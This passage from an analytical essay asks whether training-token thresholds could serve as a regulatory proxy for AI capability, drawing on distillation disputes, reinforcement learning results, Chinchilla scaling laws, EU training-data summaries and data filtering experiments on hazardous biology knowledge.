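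The US government backed the accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" and calling distillation the core of their development strategy. Some details are hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 4.5 was out by then, and R1 had been released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but that would explain only part of the discrepancy.

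The accused companies have offered little in reply. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article relies on Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in its R1 report. It acknowledged that its base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some of the web pages it collected contained answers from those models, but said that it had not deliberately included such text in the final phase of pre-training.

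Outside assessments rely heavily on the accusers' disclosures. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes from them that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the figures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall. Nobody outside these companies can say how much worse their models would have been without it. The published experiments with R1 and s1 are better evidence that small amounts of copied text can have large effects.

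### Few tasks, many attempts

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a stronger teacher. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 answers to each question. For mathematics, a program gives an answer a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't (there is a separate reward for following the required format). The training program then compares each answer's reward, r, with those of the other answers to the same question:

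A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, A is about +1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, A is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, directly from its V3 base model. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The questions contained very little text. DeepSeek describes its reinforcement learning data as including 26,000 mathematics problems averaging 122 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens in total.

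R1 combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 was built on the same base model and therefore has the same pre-training data, so comparing the two gives an idea of what the later stages can add.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests (share of human competitors beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% |
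| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults repaired) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |

The gains are largest on tasks where a program can check the answer and smaller on factual recall. R1 improved only modestly at software repair, which is closer to agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. DeepSeek attributed this to having very little reinforcement learning data for engineering and expected the next version to do better.

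Developers have since spent much more on this stage. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1, including R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data, at $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it quoted for V3. That is well below the 20% of compute that Erben and colleagues report for R1, although rental costs and computing operations aren't directly comparable. By 2026 the share could be far higher. Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied.

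OpenAI may be the clearest example. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress came from post-training and reinforcement learning alone. If this is right, GPT-4o and GPT-5 would have had the same pre-training token count.

The essay *How Well Does RL Scale*, however, argues that reinforcement learning improves models surprisingly little as compute increases, and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning. On this view, the improvement for answers of a fixed length is too small to drive AI progress, and much of the future gain will have to come from using more compute each time a model is run.

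DeepSeek's results partly support this, since R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer as its scores rose. But extra compute during use did little for a model without the training. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, its AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Reinforcement learning may add less than the headline scores suggest if answer length is fixed, but users don't have to fix it, and regulators have to plan for how people will use the model.

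Once one developer has paid for a long reinforcement learning run, others can use distillation to copy the results cheaply. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on examples generated by R1.

### Does the base model's data explain the gains?

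A defender of token thresholds could reply that these methods work only on a model that has already learned from a great deal of data, which a threshold could have counted. There is good evidence for this. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their Qwen model had seen large amounts of reasoning in pre-training and that the 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from the experiment that the ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

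The reward formula gives another reason. The model learns from a question only if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds. If it has a chance p of getting any one attempt right, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

At R1-Zero's initial AIME accuracy of 15.6%, this is about 93%. For a weak model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it is under 2%, and nearly all the compute is wasted. Similarly, in practice, DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7-billion- and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Reinforcement learning began to work only when DeepSeek moved to larger models.

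Model size wasn't the only factor, however. DeepSeek later got Qwen2-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. Qwen2-Math was specialised in mathematics, so the content of its earlier training probably mattered too.

The reply is therefore largely right about the cause, but it doesn't solve the problem with the threshold. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. The table shows three models built on the 32-billion-parameter version, with and without Qwen2.5's training data counted. The s1 figure assumes its examples are as long as DeepSeek's.

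| Model | AIME 2024 | Tokens, base model included | Tokens added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | About 18 trillion | Not applicable |
| s1-32B, with longer thinking | 56.7% | About 18 trillion | About 5 million |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | About 18 trillion | 4.3 billion |

If the law counts the base model's data, a threshold of 10 trillion tokens covers all three models, but their counts are practically identical and don't reflect that two of them reason far better than the third. The same rule would cover every modification of a popular open model, including trivial ones, along with Qwen2.5 models small enough to run on a phone. A regulator that tested only the base model would miss the improvement, but it would be overwhelmed if it required new tests after every change.

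A law that counts only the data each developer adds would miss both improved models by a wide margin. The s1 run would stay under a threshold of 10 million tokens, let alone 10 trillion. The need for a strong base model is also a weak barrier, because anyone can download one. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes, fine-tuning s1 would have cost about $14.

A law could also count the teacher model's training data, but most developers of student models don't have that information. The s1 researchers, for example, could not have reported how many tokens Gemini was trained on, because Google doesn't publish the number. The rule would also treat a model that learned from a thousand of the teacher's answers the same as one that learned from a hundred million.

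### Do distilled models inherit their teacher's legal status?

Under the EU's compute rule, a student model's total doesn't include its teacher's training compute, because the European Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". Compute spent on weights that the developer reuses, such as those of a base model, still counts.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on 4.3 billion tokens from a private 100-billion-parameter teacher model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

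| Step | Compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model on 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, one pass | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Yes |
| Generating the answers | 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, plus any discarded answers | Yes, unless the answers are public |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |

The student's total compute is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold for systemic risk. With the teacher included, it would be more than three times the threshold. Fine-tuning and generating the answers add only about 0.05%, far less than the 30% error the Commission accepts in estimates of total compute. The Commission could still designate the student on the basis of its capabilities, but it would have no numerical signal to do so.

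New York originally took the opposite approach. As first adopted, the RAISE Act counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another one and the compute for it cost more than a set minimum, even if the distilled model's own training fell below the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The amendments of March 2026 removed that clause, so a distilled model now has to pass the threshold itself, and a model like the one in the table would fall far short.

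The clause addressed a real gap, but it would have been hard to apply. Its minimum cost would have exempted small projects, including s1, which doubled a model's score for the price of a meal. Officials would have had to prove where the training text came from, which the disputes of 2026 suggest is difficult when a developer buys transcripts from resellers or uses other people's accounts to hide its identity. They would also have had to decide how much of a teacher model's output a model must be trained on to count as distilled, since even ordinary web crawls now contain many answers from other companies' models, as DeepSeek found.

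## Does more training data mean a more capable model?

Training a model on more text usually makes it more capable, although each extra trillion tokens helps less than the last. But a token threshold would have to compare models of different sizes from different developers, and token count is a poor guide to capability across such models. In their EU summaries, developers now select the same size band for training text for a 3-billion-parameter open model as for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

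### The evidence that data matters

Before 2022, developers mostly spent extra compute on larger models. In an influential 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher differed considerably in size, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested this advice by training over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, so a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens. They estimated that Gopher's developers should have built a model a quarter of the size and trained it on about four times as much text. Hoffmann's team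 then trained such a model, Chinchilla. The table gives scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, where guessing yields 25%. The compute figures come from the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.6% |

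Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on only 4 of 62 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench. The two models were trained with roughly the same compute, so most of the improvement probably came from training a smaller model on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the training algorithm and the tokeniser slightly, and they warn that Chinchilla is more likely to have seen some test material because it was trained on four times as much text.

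The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is the strongest argument for a token threshold, because ranking the two models by training tokens puts them in the right order of capability, while ranking them by parameters does not. But GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on the same number of tokens, and their scores differ by 16 points.

### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

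L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited data, because no model could predict exactly what a person will write next. A/P^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters (P), and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens (D). Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

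Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original values were wrong. They had no access to the original data, so they recovered 240 results from the colours and positions of points in a published chart. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding in the published paper made the errors worse.

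| Coefficient | Original, before rounding | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The correction matters for converting a compute threshold into a token threshold. The original coefficients implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20, which the paper's other two methods supported. The corrected coefficients also give about 20. The correction did not change the main finding that model size and training data should grow together. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis with a more exact reading of the chart and reached the same conclusion, but with a margin of uncertainty more than forty times as wide as in the original paper.

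Under the corrected formula, doubling the tokens cuts the data term by about 22%, and doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 21%. Neither change affects the other term. If a developer keeps training a small model on more text, its loss therefore approaches a floor set by the model's size.

### How many tokens match the EU's threshold?

If every developer used 20 tokens per parameter, P would equal D/20, and the formula for compute would become

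C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Under this rule, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 5.8 trillion tokens, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ to about 18 trillion. The corrected scaling law gives similar figures of 5.3 trillion and 16 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues' table pairs 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 5.9 trillion tokens. The faulty coefficients imply a ratio of 70 tokens per parameter, at which the EU's threshold would correspond to about 11 trillion tokens.

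The best ratio of 20 tokens per parameter stays fairly stable as models grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes this to α and β being nearly equal. The ratio is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is compute, and with the corrected values that exponent is only about −0.03. A hundredfold increase in compute would lower the ratio by about 11%.

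The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data and the type of model. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which better text lowered this ratio. For diffusion language models, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule for the same compute, with a correspondingly smaller model. At the EU's threshold, that would mean roughly 13 to 39 trillion tokens instead of 5.8 trillion.

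When officials convert a token count, D, into an estimate of compute, any error in the count grows, because compute rises with the square of D. A tokeniser that splits the same text into 1.5 times as many tokens would make the estimate 2.25 times as high.

### Why small models get so much text

The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Each token a model reads or writes in use takes about two operations per parameter, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run. If millions of people will use a model, the developer can save money by training a smaller one for longer. Researchers call this over-training, a slightly misleading name because the model keeps improving.

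Under the corrected formula, for example, a 35-billion-parameter model would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, 2.6 times as many as Chinchilla, to reach the same loss. Training it would take 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 30% more than Chinchilla. But it would use 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations for each token processed in use, so its total compute for training and use would fall below Chinchilla's after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A threshold of 2 trillion training tokens would cover the smaller model but not Chinchilla, even though their predicted loss is the same.

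*Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) gives the cost of use as the reason Meta trained its Llama models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. A smaller model can be much cheaper to use. DeepSeek charges $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro and $0.28 for the smaller V4-Flash, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. DeepSeek trained both on almost the same number of tokens, 33 trillion for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash.

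Over-training is now so common that it has shaped EU policy. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The European Commission set its threshold for general-purpose models at 10²³ FLOP, over 800 times as much compute, and described that figure as typical for 1-billion-parameter models trained on large amounts of data.

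### Thirty-six trillion tokens in a very small model

Model C, the most extreme example in the Commission's guidelines, has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would use that much data to train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute. Training Model C took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a three-thousandth of that.

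The table uses the corrected scaling law to compare it with Chinchilla and with a hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 0.43 | 0.02 | 2.27 |
| Hypothetical model | 7 billion | 0.043 trillion | 0.18 | 0.27 | 2.27 |

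Model C has 26 times as many training tokens as Chinchilla but a clearly higher predicted loss. The rounded coefficients in the original paper give losses of about 2.18 for Model C and 1.94 for Chinchilla, so the order doesn't depend on the correction. A model with a loss of 1.97 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, compared with about 10% at a loss of 2.27, which is a large difference when averaged over trillions of tokens.

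More data could not close the gap, because Model C's predicted loss would be 2.24 even with unlimited text. The hypothetical model would match Model C after 43 billion tokens, about 1/830 of the number Model C processed.

These predictions for Model C apply the formula far outside the range of the runs it was fitted to. The highest ratio in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments was 341 tokens per parameter, according to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026), and Model C's ratio is about 176 times as high. Its developer also used different text and a different tokeniser, both of which change the loss, so the formula can't predict the loss one would measure on the real model. The size floor is a more robust prediction than any exact loss. Better data and training methods may also have made Model C more capable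 than the comparison suggests.

Kricheli and colleagues also explain why extrapolating to unusual ratios is risky. If researchers train every model on 20 tokens per parameter, the size term and the data term shrink together, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from each. Many sets of coefficients then fit the results equally well but give different predictions for models with other ratios. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models and compared formulas fitted at fixed ratios with formulas fitted to more varied runs. The formulas fitted to varied runs made better predictions for new models in 97.3% of comparisons. Of 24 published sets of experiments, 13 failed the paper's test for a wide enough range of ratios, although Hoffmann and colleagues' set passed.

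Later researchers have also changed the formula itself. Kricheli and colleagues describe one version, Farseer, in which the value of extra data depends on model size. Its developers trained about 1,000 models and report that Farseer predicts runs outside the fitted range with much smaller errors than the Chinchilla formula.

A regulator who relied on experience with typical models would face the same problem as these researchers. As long as developers all used the same ratio of training tokens to model size, models trained on more data would always be larger, and data volume would appear to predict capability very well. That pattern would fail once a developer chose a different ratio.

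### What do the EU summaries show?

The public summaries that the AI Act requires now provide a natural test, because they put models from many developers into the same three size bands. The highest band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI selects it for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic selects it for Claude Opus 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Two models with 3 billion parameters are also in this band. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reports 11 trillion tokens for one, counted with a tokeniser from Meta's Llama family, and Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Ministral 3 lists the other.

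Microsoft (2025) puts Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, in the middle band for training data. Modular's *Phi-4* page lists 9.8 trillion training tokens, which is 2% below the highest band. Microsoft also puts Phi-2 in the middle band, although it came out in 2023, a year before Phi-4.

DeepSeek-V4 is harder to place in a band from its developer's technical documentation, which gives the number of parameters but not the size of the training data (DeepSeek, 2026). The Decoder's figures of 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens would put both versions in the highest band, and NVIDIA's description of V4-Pro also lists it there.

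The table ranks seven models by number of training tokens. The two DeepSeek models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the table counts only those. The compute figures cover pre-training only and come from the usual formula.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
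| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion (of 1.6 trillion) | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion (of 285 billion) | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Apertus 1.5, larger version | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 240 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Apertus 1.5, smaller version | 8 billion | 17 trillion | 2,100 | 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
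| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 700 | 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

All the developers used far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the lowest ratio is 12 times that. Model C was trained on the most tokens but took the least compute. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between tokens and compute is about 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order on both measures. Without Model C, it is about 0.7. The sample is small and not random, but it shows how much a single over-trained model can weaken the correlation.

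Wider collections of summaries show the same pattern. In July 2026, Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 models. Six were in the highest text band, five in the middle and none in the lowest. The highest band contained four models from large American companies (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark), along with SmolLM3 and an earlier version of Apertus. Three of the five in the middle band were versions of Microsoft's Phi.

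All the leading commercial models in this comparison are in the highest band, so a threshold of 10 trillion tokens would have missed none of them. That is an advantage for a filter, but the threshold would also select models that can run on a laptop. The sample is small, too. AIAL, a research group that grades the summaries, had found 80 by December 2026 but listed another 46 models for which it believed a summary was missing (*GPAI Training Transparency*). In August it had found only 39, and it reported that MiniMax was the only Chinese company with one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

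### Equal data, unequal scores

Compute is itself only a proxy for capability, so test scores are a better check. The three Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 allow a fairly clean comparison, because they differ in size but were fine-tuned on the same examples. The table shows their science scores, pre-training data and compute.

| Open model | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Approximate compute | GPQA Diamond |
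|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | About 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 33.8% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | About 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | About 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 62.1% |

The three models were trained on nearly the same number of tokens, so data volume can't explain the 28-point difference between the smallest and the largest. A threshold based on training data would cover all three models or none.

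A model can also outperform another of the same size that was trained on more tokens. Hugging Face reports in *SmolLM3* (2025) that its model outperforms the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, although it trained SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens and Alibaba used up to 18 trillion for the Qwen2.5 family. The content of the data and the training method must have mattered more here than the amount of data.

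The choice of test also affects such comparisons. DeepSeek reports that V4 is competitive with the leading American models on a range of tests. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that DeepSeek had not used. V4 did worse on several of these, including tests of reasoning, software engineering and cyber skills. A regulator measuring how well token counts predict capability would first have to decide which scores to trust.

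### How much human text is left?

Even if developers returned to 20 tokens per parameter, they might not have enough text to maintain that ratio as their models grew. At that ratio, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

For comparison, the Common Crawl text behind DCLM contained 240 trillion tokens before cleaning and 24 trillion after, so the 10-trillion-parameter model would need nearly all of the uncleaned text, including spam and duplicates. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), among others, have studied the supply of text as a limit on further scaling. V4-Pro and Model C have already passed 24 trillion tokens, which is not a hard limit because other filters would keep more text and the web is still growing.

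Developers get past this limit partly by using other sources. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists physical texts that the company acquired. OpenAI uses transcripts of audio and video, and the Swiss National AI Institute collected PDF documents and web pages in over 1,000 languages. Synthetic text and repeated passes over the same data raise the token count further.

A shortage of text would not stop models from improving. Under the corrected scaling law, making a model with 100 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens ten times as large would lower its loss by about 0.04, while giving it ten times as much text would lower the loss by about 0.013. Both options take the same compute, so the developer would do better to enlarge the model. These figures are again extrapolations, but they suggest that token counts could level off while models keep becoming more capable. A token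 threshold would then cover no models if it were set above that level, or most new models regardless of size if it were set below.

### Getting more from each token

Developers can also reach the same capability with fewer tokens by using better data. Bi and colleagues found that better text lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that models learned faster with rephrased text. Microsoft says it selected Phi-4's data for reasoning and problem-solving, combining synthetic text in the style of textbooks with strictly filtered documents.

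Capability also depends on training methods. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, switching to a newer training algorithm called AdamW lowered the loss with no additional data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how, in the later stages of training, DeepSeek first trains separate expert models for mathematics, programming, agentic work and other fields, using selected examples and reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to imitate all of them, using the experts to correct text that this model generates. The pre-training count of 33 trillion tokens doesn't reflect this later training.

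As models learn more from each token, any fixed threshold gradually becomes less effective. Suppose a model needs 10 trillion training tokens today to gain a capability that worries a regulator. If developers double what a model learns from each token, a model of the same size will need only 5 trillion, and a threshold of 10 trillion will miss it. To cover that model, the regulator would have to lower the threshold, which would also cover many older and weaker models that learned less from the same amount of text.

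### Would a higher threshold or finer bands help?

Since so many models are now in the highest band, a regulator could raise the threshold, but no single token threshold can cover V4-Pro and exclude Model C. At 20 trillion tokens, the threshold would no longer cover SmolLM3 or the smaller Apertus model. It would also miss the larger Apertus, which took more compute than any other model in the seven-model table except V4-Pro, and it would still cover Model C. Excluding Model C would require a threshold above 36 trillion tokens, which would also exclude V4-Pro, even though V4-Pro took about 75 times as much compute as Model C.

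Narrower bands have some support. Open Future, an advocacy group that had proposed its own version of the EU template, objects in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the Commission accepts broad ranges where it could have asked for precise figures. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, expects growing pressure for narrower bands or exact numbers, because the current form doesn't distinguish 12 trillion tokens from 50 trillion. Some developers already give more precise figures than the form requires. Hugging Face and the Swiss institute published their totals, and the image company Bria reported "up to 19.2 billion tokens" of text.

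Exact figures would help researchers follow how training changes over time, but they would not make token counts a better guide to capability. Bands of 10 to 20 trillion, 20 to 40 trillion and over 40 trillion tokens would put SmolLM3 in the same band as the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, and Model C in the same band as V4-Pro.

In these cases, a regulator also needs to know the size of the model. Recital 98 in the preamble to the AI Act refers to models with "at least a billion of parameters" that were also trained on a large amount of data. A law could go further and set a different token threshold for each model size. To match a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the token threshold would be about 4 trillion for a model with 400 billion parameters, 24 trillion for one with 70 billion and 560 trillion for one with 3 billion. Such a rule would sort the models sensibly, but only because it would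 be a compute threshold expressed in tokens.

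## Does data volume predict dangerous capabilities, or does content matter more?

Data volume is a weak guide to dangerous capabilities, because two models trained on the same number of tokens can differ greatly in their knowledge of a hazardous subject. In one controlled experiment, researchers removed less than a tenth of the training documents and replaced them with other text. The resulting models scored much lower on tests of dangerous biology knowledge, while their scores in other subjects barely changed. Volume is more informative when developers don't filter, since a model trained on more of the web usually gains more knowledge overall, including hazardous knowledge.

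### Two links that both have to hold

A token threshold would reliably identify dangerous models only if dangerous skills rose with general ability and general ability rose with data. Training the same model on more text does improve its general ability, but data volume predicts general ability poorly across models of different sizes.

Even two fairly strong links may not add up to one. Suppose data volume correlates with general ability at a, and general ability correlates with a dangerous skill at b. The correlation between data volume and the dangerous skill must then lie in the range

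ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.7, the correlation between data volume and danger can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. Multiplying them gives 0.49, the middle of that range, but this estimate holds only if nothing else connects data volume with danger. If the developers with the largest data sets also filter out hazardous text most thoroughly, the true correlation will be lower and could be close to zero.

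### Do dangerous skills rise with general ability?

Developers' own assessments suggest that dangerous biology skills arrive along with general ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes three assessments from 2025, all of general-purpose products. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might within months reach the company's critical level for helping novices do harm. Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. But Anthropic and OpenAI acted as a precaution, so their decisions don't establish that the models had these abilities.

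Some of the best evidence for a token threshold comes from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 of its 1,273 questions because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, their own model, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, scored about 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. Two open models of similar size but trained on far more data, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 58% and 65%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the additional data and partly to more careful tuning.

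The result depends somewhat on the test format, however. Google's Gemma 3, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 52% on the multiple-choice questions. When the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others, Gemma 3 and the 6.9-billion-parameter model both scored about 36%.

Dangerous skills can also rise with general ability while the amount of data stays the same. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of text. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, but each processed about 315 billion tokens. One test scored how well the models' predictions of mutation effects matched laboratory results, with 1 meaning that both ranked the mutations identically. From the smallest model to the largest, the score rose by 0.23 for non-viral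 proteins and by 0.20 for viral ones, which matter more for safety.

In cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities may be more closely linked to general ability, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of closely intertwined abilities. DeepSeek-V4's results are consistent with this link. Despite its very large training set, its weaker results in the US government's tests included both software engineering and cyber skills.

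### Removing dangerous biology from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much the content of training data matters. They trained several models from scratch with the same design and the same number of tokens, 550 billion, and varied only which documents the models saw. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web, and the last 50 billion contained a larger share of scientific papers and instructions.

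The researchers built the filter from a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the second phase and removed only 4.96% of all documents in that phase. The filtered models made slightly more than one pass over their remaining text so that they processed as many tokens as the unfiltered model.

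| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice (guessing: 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately (guessing: 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the strict filter lowered the score to the level of guessing. In the multiple-choice format, it removed about two-fifths of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

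All three models would have the same count of tokens seen and the same estimated training compute. Filtering would slightly reduce the count of unique tokens, but by far too little to show that a model had lost most of its knowledge of one subject.

The experiment is better evidence about models' knowledge than about their practical ability. WMDP-Bio tests whether a model can recall facts, and O'Brien and colleagues note that helping with a real weapon may also require interpreting images and using tools over many steps. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size.

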